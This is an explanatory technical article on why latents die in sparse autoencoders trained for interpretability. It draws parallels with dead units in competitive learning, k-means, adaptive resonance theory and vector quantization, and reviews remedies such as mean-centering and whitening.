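# Training instabilities in sparse autoencoders, seen through research on competitive learning

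## What do sparse autoencoders share with competitive networks?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It turns each activation vector into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the vector from the nonzero ones. In competitive learning, a technique from neural-network research of the 1970s and 1980s, a group of units responds to each input, and training updates only the unit that responds most strongly. Researchers use competitive networks to group inputs without labels, whereas they use SAEs for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. But the training steps are closely related. Under a few simplifying assumptions, the SAE's step reduces to a rule that Erkki Oja published in 1982, applied only to the unit that responds most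 strongly.

### Why researchers train SAEs

Single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, their directions overlap, and a readout along one picks up some of the others. This does little harm if few features are present at once.

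An SAE is meant to undo the packing. It has many more hidden units, called latents, than the activation vector has dimensions, and it can use only a few of them on each input. Researchers hope that each latent will come to represent one feature. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. They had tried more powerful dictionary-learning methods but abandoned them, partly because SAEs scale better and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the network itself cannot access. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

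Researchers dispute how much these latents reveal about the underlying network. In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) cite work in which SAEs trained on a language model with random weights got interpretability scores very similar to those of SAEs trained on a trained model. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. These results are a reason to examine what the training procedure itself contributes.

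### The parts of an SAE

Write x for an activation vector. The standard SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E is a matrix with one row eᵢ for each latent. The decoder D has one column dᵢ for each latent, and these columns are the atoms of the dictionary. The vector c is a bias that the SAE subtracts at the input and adds back at the output, and b is the encoder bias. The pre-activation of latent i is eᵢ·(x − c) + bᵢ. ReLU replaces negative pre-activations with zero, so latent i is active only when eᵢ·(x − c) exceeds the threshold −bᵢ.

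Training lowers the loss

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activation and so drives weak activations to zero. It also shrinks the activations that remain, which Gao and colleagues consider a drawback. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Most SAE training prevents this by holding the decoder columns at length one. *Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, resets them to that length after every batch for the same reason. *K-SVD* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) describes the same drift toward large atoms and small coefficients in earlier sparse-coding methods, and the same solution.

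TopK training drops the penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. For each input, it keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced this rule for image data, with no nonlinearity other than the selection and with tied weights, meaning that each latent uses the same vector for encoding and decoding. Gao and colleagues brought the rule to large language models. A current version, in *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), has both biases, a ReLU before the selection, and unit-length decoder columns. Gao and colleagues found training curves with and without the ReLU indistinguishable, because the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive.

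### Competitive learning, k-means and vector quantization

The chapter *Competitive Learning* (1986) sets out a simple version of the older method. Units in a cluster inhibit one another until only the one with the largest input stays on, and a unit learns if and only if it wins. The winner gives up a fixed fraction of the weight on each of its input lines and redistributes that weight equally among the lines that are active. Geometrically, its weight vector moves a fraction of the way toward the input. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, gives the rule in its general form, with a learning rate η:

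Δw = η(x − w) for the winner, and Δw = 0 for every other unit

The winner is the unit whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with x. If all the vectors have length one, this unit also has the largest product w·x and the weight vector closest to x.

The same update can be derived from k-means, which chooses a fixed number of prototype vectors to minimize the summed squared distance between each input and its nearest prototype. The textbook procedure alternates between assigning every input to its nearest prototype and moving each prototype to the mean of its inputs. In *Convergence Properties of the K-Means Algorithms*, Bottou and Bengio derive an online version by gradient descent on ½|x − w|². This gives the competitive rule, in which the nearest prototype moves by η(x − w) and the others don't move. If η is 1/n for a prototype's nth input, the prototype is always the exact mean of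 the inputs assigned to it so far.

Vector quantization is the engineering use of the same idea. A fixed codebook of prototypes stands in for the data, and a sender transmits only the index of the nearest one. (The letter k is a nuisance here. In k-means it counts prototypes, while in TopK it counts winners. An SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 1 corresponds to k-means with 32,768 prototypes.)

### The link at k = 1

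Take a TopK SAE and strip it down. Let k be 1, drop both biases, tie the weights, and give each latent a single vector w of length one. The winner for input x is the latent with the largest w·x. Call that value y. The reconstruction is yw, and the loss is

|x − yw|² = |x|² − 2y(w·x) + y²|w|² = |x|² − (w·x)²

The data fix |x|², so training can only increase the squared projection of each input onto its winner.

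For the gradient, note that w enters the loss twice, once as decoder and once as encoder. Descent through the decoder moves w by an amount proportional to y(x − yw). Descent through the encoder contributes a multiple of x, with the factor w·(x − yw) = y − y|w|², which is zero when w has length one. What remains, with the factor of 2 absorbed into η, is

Δw = η y(x − yw) = η (w·x)(x − (w·x)w)

Oja (1982) derived this rule for a single linear neuron in *A Simplified Neuron Model as a Principal Component Analyzer*. Oja's neuron learns from every input, whereas each latent in the stripped SAE applies the rule only to the inputs it wins. The step is perpendicular to w, so for small η it rotates w and barely changes its length. Oja also observes that the length stays near one without explicit normalization.

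The derivation is an inference from the published equations, not a result that any of these papers states. Mehlig comes near it from the other side, by writing the competitive rule as a special case of a multi-unit version of Oja's rule:

Δwᵢ = η yᵢ(x − Σⱼ yⱼwⱼ)

The same update rule gives competitive learning if the winner's output is 1 and all others are 0, and the stripped SAE if the winner's output is w·x. If k outputs can be nonzero, the rule has the form of the decoder step in an ordinary TopK SAE.

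The stripped SAE turns its winning vector in the same direction as k-means does, but by a different amount. The k-means step η(x − w) has one part along w, which only changes its length, and one part perpendicular to w, η(x − yw), which turns it. The SAE's step is the perpendicular part multiplied by y. For an input of length one at an angle θ from the winner, the k-means step turns the vector in proportion to sin θ and the SAE's step in proportion to sin θ cos θ. The two are nearly equal at small angles but differ at large ones. An input 80° away turns the SAE's winner no more than an input 10° away does, whereas under k-means the distant input has almost six times the effect. Angles this large are realistic at the start of training. With 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given input typically lies about 81° from it, so a latent's early wins turn it slowly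 under plain gradient descent.

K-means and Oja's rule also converge to different points. A k-means prototype ends at the mean of its inputs. Oja proved that his neuron's weights converge to the leading eigenvector of the input correlation matrix, which is the direction with the largest average squared projection. The proof assumes mild conditions on the data and a shrinking learning rate. For a latent in competition, the theorem holds only once the latent's set of inputs has stopped changing.

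Aharon and colleagues describe the same contrast in batch form. They treat k-means as an extreme case of sparse coding, in which each signal may use only one atom, with a coefficient of 1. Their K-SVD algorithm updates an atom by a singular value decomposition of the signals that use it, which at one atom per signal yields the leading direction of that group. With the coefficient fixed at 1, the same update returns the mean, as k-means requires. If the coefficient is free, the method is gain-shape vector quantization, in which the codebook stores directions and the code carries a separate size. Gain-shape quantization is therefore the classical method closest to a k = 1 SAE, closer than k-means, which also fixes the coefficient.

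The mean and the leading eigenvector often point in similar directions. In Oja's example, each input is one fixed direction plus symmetric noise, and the leading eigenvector is that fixed direction, as the mean would be. The two differ more when inputs have unequal lengths. For a latent that wins (3, 0) and (1, 1), the mean points 14° above the horizontal and the leading eigenvector only 6°, because the eigenvector weights each input by its squared length. Gao and colleagues scale all inputs to length one, which removes this effect.

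### One update in numbers

Take three units in the plane, the input x = (0.8, 0.6) and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Unit | Weights | w·x | Squared distance to x | After the SAE step | After the competitive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.40 | (1, 0.048) | (0.98, 0.06) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.80 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −0.96 | 3.92 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) |

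Unit A wins by either measure. Its reconstruction is (0.8, 0), the residual is (0, 0.6), and the SAE step is 0.1 × 0.8 × (0, 0.6) = (0, 0.048). Once rescaled to length one, the new vector lowers the reconstruction error on this input from 0.36 to 0.315. The vector has turned by 2.7°, compared with 3.5° under the competitive rule.

Even at k = 1, TopK may not select the latent whose direction fits the input best. Unit C points almost directly away from x, so with a coefficient of −0.96 it would leave an error of only 0.078, far below A's. K-SVD allows negative coefficients and would choose C. TopK does not, because it ranks signed scores and SAE activations are not negative.

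### Where the identity breaks

Real SAEs depart from the stripped version in several ways, and some departures matter more than others.

With several winners, each active latent moves according to a residual that all of them share, so its update depends on which other latents were active. The encoder term that vanished at k = 1 also returns whenever the active directions overlap. Budd and colleagues describe how a TopK SAE is more flexible than k-means. K-means assigns one constant vector to each region of the input space, while a TopK SAE applies a linear map plus a constant in each region and has a region for every possible set of k latents. Ten latents with k = 2 give 45 regions. On 100 points from three clusters in the plane, their TopK SAEs had a lower error than k-means, but a higher one than k-means with a separate principal direction fitted in each cluster. Another good reason to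 want more than one winner is that, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct perfectly by scattering latents densely through the space, but those latents would be uninteresting.

Separate encoder and decoder weights are a deeper change, since a competitive network uses one vector for both, and a unit that moves toward an input therefore responds to it more strongly. Leaving out the shared bias c, the decoder column in an untied SAE moves in proportion to zᵢ(x − x̂), and the encoder row moves along the input in proportion to dᵢ·(x − x̂). At k = 1, dᵢ·(x − x̂) equals dᵢ·x − zᵢ, so if the activation exceeds the input's projection onto the decoder column, the update weakens the latent's response to the input it just won. In practice, untying the weights often makes only a modest difference. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned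 Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps them tied and cites earlier work that found little loss in performance. Gao and colleagues untie them but initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so training begins from the tied case.

Budd and colleagues prove that the regions of a TopK SAE form a power diagram, a partition in which each latent has a center and a weight that enlarges or shrinks its region. The weight is 2bᵢ + |eᵢ|². Without biases and with encoder rows of length one, all the weights are equal, and at k = 1 the regions are exactly those of k-means. Raising a latent's bias or lengthening its encoder row makes it take inputs from its neighbors. Standard practice fixes the length of the decoder columns but not of the encoder rows.

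Bricken and colleagues train with Adam, which keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If all of a latent's gradients are ten times smaller than another's, Adam still moves it by about as much, which largely cancels the slow start described above. Adam also keeps moving a latent for a while after its last win, until the running average of its gradients decays. It doesn't move a latent that has never won, because that latent's averages are zero.

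### Why a unit that never wins cannot learn

The last point holds for every method in this section. Suppose latent i is not among the k winners for input x. Its activation is zero, so its decoder column contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and changing that column does not change the loss. A small change to its encoder row or bias shifts its pre-activation slightly but, barring an exact tie, does not lift it into the top k, so the activation stays at zero and the loss does not change. All of the latent's gradients on this input are therefore zero. The same argument applies to any latent below its threshold in a ReLU SAE, where the L1 penalty adds no gradient because it penalizes only activations above zero. If latent i is never active on a dataset, its total gradient over that dataset is also zero.

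The competitive learning rule likewise leaves the losing units' weights unchanged (Δw = 0). Mehlig notes that units very far from every input may never move and calls them dead units. Makhzani and Frey drew this parallel themselves. They observed that at low k, their autoencoder's first passes over the data assign single hidden units to groups of training cases, much as k-means does. Later passes reinforce the same units, and the gradient never reaches the others, which they also call dead.

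A zero gradient explains why a dead latent stays dead, but explains little about how it lost every input. Nothing acts on the dead latent itself, but it can still revive because the winning latents and the shared bias c keep changing, and a change in either can let it win an input.

### Three failures

Dead units are the most visible failure that sparse autoencoders and competitive networks share. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens (words or fragments of words). They found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures.

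In a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, a latent's threshold can drift upward in a self-reinforcing way. Every input that activates the latent pushes its threshold up by an amount proportional to λ, and the reconstruction error can counter that push only on those same inputs. Inputs that the threshold already shuts out have no effect on it. This, too, is an inference from the loss, but self-reinforcing drift has a long history in competitive systems. *Competitive Learning* recounts how Frank Rosenblatt, the inventor of the perceptron, built a network to split patterns into two classes without a teacher. The class that began with more patterns received more reinforcement, its weights grew without limit, and it eventually captured every pattern.

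The remaining failure is irreproducibility. *Competitive Learning* already warns that the grouping a cluster of units finds depends on the starting weights and on the order of the inputs. Bottou and Bengio measured the effect of the starting point by fitting six prototypes to 150 measurements of iris flowers, with twenty random starts for each algorithm. The final error ranged from 3300 to 5800, but the choice of algorithm hardly affected the average, which stayed between 4050 and 4080. This variation is tolerable in compression, since anyone can keep the best of twenty codebooks, and two different codebooks with the same error are equally useful. It is a bigger problem for interpretability, because if a second seed gives the same error with different latents, at least one of the two dictionaries has missed features that the other found, or has found features that are not there.

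## Why do some units in a competitive network never win?

The early papers point to three reasons a unit comes to lose every input. The unit can start too far from the data, another unit can gain an early lead that reinforces itself, or the data can move away from a unit that used to win.

### Silent cells in a model of the visual cortex

The problem appears in one of the first computer simulations of competitive learning. In *Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex*, von der Malsburg (1973) asked whether cells in the visual cortex could come to prefer bars of light at particular angles through learning alone. The model has 169 excitatory cells, which receive signals from 19 input fibers through random weights. Each of the nine stimuli switches on seven fibers. A cell fires only if its total input exceeds a threshold. Firing cells excite their immediate neighbors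 and, through inhibitory cells, suppress cells slightly farther away.

When a cell fires, its weights from the active fibers grow, and the model then rescales all of the cell's weights to keep their sum constant. Von der Malsburg describes the result as positive feedback. A cell that fires for a stimulus receives more input from it the next time, fires harder and learns faster.

| Response of the 169 cells | Before learning | After 20 passes | After 100 passes |
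|---|---|---|---|
| None, to any stimulus | 12 | 43 | 21 |
| To one range of angles | 87 | 118 | 147 |
| To several separate ranges | 70 | 8 | 1 |

Most cells became selective, as hoped, but the share of silent cells rose from 7% to 25% over the first 20 passes through the stimuli. A likely reason, though this is an inference, is that cells that fire more strongly also suppress the cells around them more. The average output of the excitatory cells to the training stimuli rose from 0.25 to 1.8 over the 100 passes.

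The number of silent cells later fell by half, perhaps because neighboring cells excited them. One of von der Malsburg's example cells responded to nothing through pass 20. After that, its neighbors occasionally pushed it over the threshold, and by pass 100 it had a sharp preference. Latents in a sparse autoencoder have no excitatory neighbors, so they cannot recover this way.

Another of von der Malsburg's experiments gives direct evidence that silent cells do not learn. He tripled the strength of twelve arbitrarily chosen connections in the trained network, rescaled the weights and ran 40 more passes. Ten of the connections led to cells that responded to some input. Tripling and rescaling had raised their combined strength from 0.963 to 2.351, and learning brought it back to 1.026. The other two connections led to cells that never fired, and their strengths stayed high.

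### Starting too far from the data

David Rumelhart and David Zipser encountered dead units, which never win, when they moved from pairs of dots to letters. In their first experiments in *Competitive Learning*, each stimulus lit two adjacent points on a small grid. Together the stimuli covered the whole grid, and the units shared them roughly equally. The letters, drawn on a grid of 7 by 14 points, left many points permanently dark. By chance, one unit might have most of its weight on these unused points while another had most of its weight on points common to all the letters. The first unit would then never win. Rumelhart and Zipser had to modify the learning rule for the letter experiments, either by letting losing units learn a little or by adjusting each unit's threshold according to how often it won.

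A small example shows why a unit may never win. Suppose the data form two tight clusters on a line, at 0 and 2, and the network has two units, enough for one per cluster. Unit A starts at 4 and unit B at 10. For each input, the nearer unit wins and moves halfway to it.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | A after the step | B after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 1.5 | 10 |
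| 2 | 0.5 | 8 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 0 | 1.75 | 10 | 0.875 | 10 |

If the inputs keep alternating, A eventually swings between 0.67 and 1.33. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the range narrows to between 0.95 and 1.05. So A settles at about 1, the mean of the two clusters, and represents neither well. The average squared error is about 1, whereas it would be zero with a unit on each cluster.

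The rule cannot move the units from the bad arrangement to the good one. A is already where its own error is lowest. With A at 1, B could win an input only from a position between −1 and 3, and it cannot get there because it receives no updates.

### An early lead that feeds itself

If B starts at 4.01 instead of 10, its position is practically as good as A's, but A is still nearer to both clusters. When the input 2 arrives, A wins by 0.01 and moves to 3, so its lead on that input grows to 1.01. B never wins. If B had started at 3.99, it would have won every input and A would have won none.

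In Rosenblatt's self-taught perceptron, a similar runaway eventually led one class to capture every pattern. According to *Competitive Learning*, this happened even when the classes started out equal, because chance fluctuations in the order of the patterns soon gave one class a majority. Rosenblatt limited the growth of the weights by shrinking them all by a fixed fraction before each increase, which made an even split stable.

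Limiting the weights does not always ensure that every unit wins some inputs. In the example on the line, no weight grows without limit, yet A wins every input by moving closer to the data. Rumelhart and Zipser gave every unit the same fixed total weight and still had to deal with units that might never win.

The cleanest evidence that an early lead can keep other units from winning comes from a simulation in which all units started at the same value. In *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning*, DeSieno set fifteen units to 0.5 and trained them on products of two random numbers between 0 and 1, so most inputs were small. Under the ordinary rule, several units had won no inputs after 3,200 steps at a learning rate of 0.10, and several had won none after 9,600 steps at a rate of 0.01. DeSieno's remedy was a "conscience", a bias against units that win too often.

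DeSieno then left a gap in the data between 0.2 and 0.4. Only one unit crossed it, and that unit then won every input on the left. This was unavoidable because units that win only inputs on the right stay above 0.4, at least 0.2 away from any input on the left, while the unit that crossed is never more than 0.2 away.

If DeSieno made the gap by discarding the values that fell in it, about 69% of the inputs were on the left. One unit had to represent all of them, while the other fourteen were available for the remaining 31%. Units can therefore be badly distributed even if they win, and counting dead units doesn't detect this problem.

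### Data that shift during training

A good arrangement can also fail later. Suppose A is at 0 and B is at 2, one on each cluster, and both clusters then shift left by 1.5. The cluster that B used to win is now at 0.5, which is closer to A. A wins both clusters and settles at −0.5, and B is dead, even though it had won half of all inputs until then. On this line, any shift left by more than half the distance between the clusters has the same effect.

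Stephen Grossberg, who developed some of the earliest competitive networks, treated changing data as the central problem. Grossberg (1993) writes in *Self-Organizing Neural Networks for Stable Control of Autonomous Behavior* that a brain has to learn in real time, in surroundings that change and contain unexpected events. His concern was broader than dead units, since he wanted to know whether what a network has learned will survive further learning.

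Grossberg proved in 1976 that a simple competitive network reaches a perfectly stable classification if the patterns are sparse enough or the units numerous enough. Otherwise the classification may keep changing. Rumelhart and Zipser's *Competitive Learning* acknowledges this result and notes that most of its experiments don't meet these conditions, since they have far more patterns than units. In a 1987 paper also called *Competitive Learning*, Grossberg wrote that all of Rumelhart and Zipser's models learn in a way that is "temporally unstable".

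Instability can occur without any new inputs. Suppose the inputs are 0, 0.9, 1.1 and 2, with unit A at 0.45 and unit B at 1.55, each at the mean of the two inputs it wins. A long run of 0s pulls A down to about 0. If 0.9 comes next, it is closer to B, so it switches from A's category to B's. Later, a long run of 2s pulls B up to about 2, and the next 0.9 goes back to A. As long as such runs keep occurring among mixed data, 0.9 will keep switching between the two units.

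Lowering the learning rate toward zero would stop this, but it would also stop the network from learning anything new. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, call this conflict the stability-plasticity dilemma. Their answer, adaptive resonance theory (ART), adds a test between winning and learning:

1. The input activates a layer of feature detectors, and these send weighted signals to a layer of category units. In the simplest version, the category unit with the largest total input wins.
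2. The winner sends back its template, the pattern of features that it has learned to expect. Only the features present in both the input and the template stay active.
3. If too little of the input survives, a reset signal shuts the winner off for as long as the input lasts, and another unit gets its turn.
4. The search ends when a template matches well enough or when it reaches a unit that has not learned anything yet. Only then does learning take place.

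A parameter called vigilance sets how closely an input must match a template. Suppose vigilance is 0.8 and the network measures a match by the share of the input's features that the template contains. An input that shares two of its three features with the template scores 0.67 and fails, while one that shares 30 of its 31 features scores 0.97 and passes, although each has only one feature that the template lacks. When the network makes a mistake and receives negative feedback, vigilance rises and the categories become finer.

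The test protects old categories because an input that fits a template badly cannot change it. When an input passes, the template can only lose features that the input lacks. Because there are finitely many yes-or-no features, this can happen only a limited number of times.

An ordinary competitive network needs to use all its units, but in ART, as DeSieno points out, vigilance determines how many the network uses, and the rest are a reserve. An unused unit doesn't have to be closer to the input than the established units, because ART can select it once they have failed the vigilance test. A plain TopK SAE has no such test, so the k latents with the largest pre-activations win however poorly they fit the input.

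### Empty cells and unused codes

Engineers encountered the same fault in vector quantization. The standard method for designing a codebook, which Yoseph Linde, Andrés Buzo and Robert Gray published in 1980, alternates between the same two steps as k-means. If a prototype's cell (the group of training vectors assigned to it) is empty, the prototype has no mean to move to. The program must then either leave the prototype in place or apply a special rule.

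With prototypes starting at 4 and 10 on the two clusters above, the first round moves the prototype at 4 to 1 and leaves the other with an empty cell. Further rounds change nothing. Linde, Buzo and Gray also proposed a way of choosing starting positions that avoids this outcome without changing the update rule. They begin with a single prototype at the mean of all the data and split it into two slightly different copies, here at, say, 0.99 and 1.01. Each copy is nearest to one cluster, and the next round moves it to that cluster's center.

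Units that never win are harder to avoid in a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a neural network that learns a codebook at the same time as the vectors the codebook has to represent. An encoder turns an image or a sound into a set of vectors. The model replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and a decoder reconstructs the original from those entries. The basic training rule moves only the entries that the model selects. In codebook collapse, the model uses only a small part of the codebook across all inputs. If it uses only 64 of its 1,024 entries, for example, each choice of entry carries at most 6 bits of information instead of 10.

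All three causes can operate in a VQ-VAE. Some entries may start where the encoder produces no vectors, while those that win early move closer to the data. The encoder is also still learning, so its outputs can drift away from entries that used to win. The usual loss makes this worse because, unlike ordinary competitive learning, which only moves winners toward the data, it also pulls the encoder's outputs toward the entries selected for them.

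### What this predicts for sparse autoencoders

If latents die for the same reasons, changing only an SAE's initialization should change how many die, and latents that start out pointing away from the activations should die most often. Shifts in the data should matter less than in a VQ-VAE, because researchers normally train an SAE on a network with frozen weights. They may still matter somewhat, because the shared bias c changes during training and so changes the encoder's input.

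Dead latents should also become more common as the number of latents grows. If the data consist of M distinct points and each input has one winner, at most M units can win at any given moment, and the rest are idle. With k winners per input, the limit is kM. Real activations are spread out, so there is no such sharp limit, but extra latents still have to beat the established ones on some inputs. Having plenty of units is one way to satisfy the conditions of Grossberg's stability result, but it also makes idle units more likely.

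An SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32 activates each latent about 9,800 times on average in 10 million tokens. If wins fell at random, practically every latent would activate at least once, so a shortage of opportunities would not explain dead latents. A latent that never activates in those tokens must be at a systematic disadvantage.

Finally, dead latents should rarely recover without outside help. In the example on the line, B could return only if A moved away, and nothing in the example would move it. A number of von der Malsburg's silent cells did recover, but their neighbors pushed them over the threshold. Each latent's history would help to distinguish the causes. A latent that starts in the wrong place never wins, while one that dies because of a shift wins for a while and then stops. If many dead latents recovered on their own late in training, when the other latents had nearly stopped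 moving, that would count against the classic account.

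## Why do latents in a sparse autoencoder die?

How many latents die depends heavily on the network that supplies the activations. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs of the same design on activations from a wide range of networks. Almost no latents died on OpenAI's language model GPT-2, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

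The number of latents seems to matter too. Gao and colleagues, also working on GPT-2, found up to 90% of latents dead without countermeasures, but their SAE had 2 million latents, compared with 8,192 for Simon and colleagues. An explanation of dead latents has to cover the differences both between networks and between SAE sizes. The most precise one so far, from Simon and colleagues, mainly covers the difference between networks.

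### A constant shift and a varying signal

Let w be a latent's encoder row and μ the mean of all the activation vectors. If the biases start at zero, the latent's first pre-activations are

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The shift, w·μ, is the same for every input. Only the signal, w·(x − μ), depends on what the input contains.

Suppose one dimension of the activations is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If w has length one, the varying dimensions contribute a signal with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the constant dimension adds about 10 to the latent's pre-activation, making it positive on every input. A weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent is never active. Only latents with almost no weight on that dimension respond to the content of the input.

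The layers where many latents die have dimensions like this one. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by γ = |μ|/|σ|, where σ is the vector of the dimensions' standard deviations. At γ = 8, if most of the variation is perpendicular to the mean, a typical input points only about 7° away from the mean, so the data lie in a narrow cone. A latent that starts out pointing away from the cone is like the unit that started at 10 when the data were at 0 and 2.

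### How many latents start out dead

A latent can die in two ways. In ReLU death, its pre-activation is negative on every input. In TopK death, its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. Simon and colleagues derive formulas for both kinds of death from γ.

They draw each encoder row at random from the vectors of length one in d dimensions. Across latents, the shift then has a roughly normal distribution with standard deviation |μ|/√d. Each latent's signal has a standard deviation of about |σ|/√d. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. If a latent's shift is below −C|σ|/√d, even the most favorable input will probably leave its pre-activation negative. The share of latents with such a shift is

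P(ReLU death) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels, so the formula applies equally to small and large networks.

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that the signals rarely change the ranking, and nearly the same k latents win on every input. The bar is then roughly the kth largest shift among the n latents, which lies t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above zero. This gives

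P(never in the top k) = Φ(t − C/γ)

Latents with ReLU death are part of this total. With n = 8,192 and k = 64, t is 2.42.

| γ | ReLU death | Never in the top 64 | Latents that ever win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.912 | about 720 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.970 | about 240 |
| 20 | 0.42 | 0.986 | about 110 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.992 | 64 |

More data hardly reduces death. Increasing the number of inputs from 100,000 to a million raises C to 4.75 but lowers ReLU death at γ = 8 only from 0.30 to 0.28.

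Simon and colleagues compared the formulas with freshly initialized SAEs on 454 layers from 19 networks that process language, images, proteins or DNA. Without any fitted parameters, the rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents was 0.82 for ReLU death and 0.89 for TopK death. A rank correlation only measures whether the formulas put the layers in the right order, and the formula for ReLU death predicts somewhat too many dead latents for some layers. At ESM3's layer 29, for example, the largest of 100,000 signals is typically 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, and such extreme inputs activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

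The result also depends on rescaling every activation vector to a common length before measuring γ. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B is −0.61. The rescaling is reasonable because, when the biases are zero, an input's length does not affect which latents have the largest pre-activations.

### Why training is slow to undo the damage

An SAE subtracts the shared bias c from every input, so it could remove the shift by learning c = μ. Simon and colleagues tracked this learning for 2 million steps on synthetic data, which let them choose γ.

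At γ = 20, the latents with TopK death left that state within about 200,000 steps. The early winners all point toward the mean μ and learn to reconstruct it. Because their decoder columns have length one, they need large activations to reproduce a long μ. Once they have captured the mean, their activations shrink, which lowers the activation needed to enter the top k and lets other latents in. In the example with two units on a line, this corresponds to A moving so that it no longer blocks B.

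Latents with ReLU death depend on the bias to recover. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias at its starting value, these latents stayed dead for the entire run, while recovery from TopK death hardly changed. Even when the bias is trained, it moves slowly. It covered about 99% of the distance to μ within 200,000 steps when γ was at most 5, but only about 90% after 2 million steps at γ = 20. When γ was 30 or more, it covered 50 to 70%, and the share of dead latents leveled off at 75 to 90%.

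One reason is that a small change in an encoder weight has an effect proportional to the size of the input, whereas a change in the bias has the same effect on every input. The weights can therefore capture a large mean much sooner, which leaves little error to push the bias toward μ. With all the weights frozen at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, but with the weights learning too, it had reached only 87% after a million. This looks like the early lead in competitive learning, except that the winning latents gain it over a bias rather than over other latents.

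How quickly dead latents recover also depends on the absolute length of the mean, which doesn't affect how many start out dead. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of latents dead, but AlphaFold3's mean is 160 times as long. After the same amount of training, the share of dead latents was still 98% on AlphaFold3 but had fallen to 83% on ESM3.

### Starting the bias at the mean

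Setting c to μ before training, a step called mean-centering, keeps most latents alive, as expected if the shift kills them. It cut the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On a middle layer of ESM3, the share stayed near zero throughout training with mean-centering but ended at about 75% without it.

The extra latents were also useful. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them well. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents covered 100, while an uncentered one with 8,192 covered 73.

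This is the best evidence for their account, because centering changes only the starting value of one vector. It also supports the predictions from competitive learning about initialization and latents that start pointing away from the data.

Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues had already used centering, starting the bias at the center of the data. But according to Simon and colleagues, nobody had clearly explained when it matters, and later work at Anthropic left it out. The choice of center can matter too. On the vision model DINOv3-B, a few extreme inputs distort the ordinary mean so badly that centering on it raised the share of dead latents at one layer from 58% to 92%. Centering on the geometric median, which extreme inputs barely affect, reduced the share to zero.

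### Activations that vary in only a few directions

Centering failed on only one of the middle layers that Simon and colleagues used for training, the one from the DNA model Evo1. It reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 96% to 73%, and 58% were still dead after training. Centering failed there because four of Evo1's 4,096 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, account for 99% of the variance. Latents that happen to align with these four have much larger pre-activations than the rest and take most of the places in the top k, so the remaining deaths are all TopK deaths.

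Whitening, which rescales the components to equal variance, left no latents dead at the start on Evo1 or any other network in the study. As Simon and colleagues gradually whitened Evo1's activations, the number of dead latents fell steadily, reaching zero about 60% of the way to full whitening. The drawback is that whitening changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct, because a direction that had a thousandth of another's variance now counts just as much in the loss.

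In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) had already described a milder version of the problem in language models. They measured effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions if the data vary equally in all directions and is lower if a few directions dominate. Attention layer outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the full dimension, compared with about 90% for the other activations they studied. Among the Llama Scope SAEs, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents.

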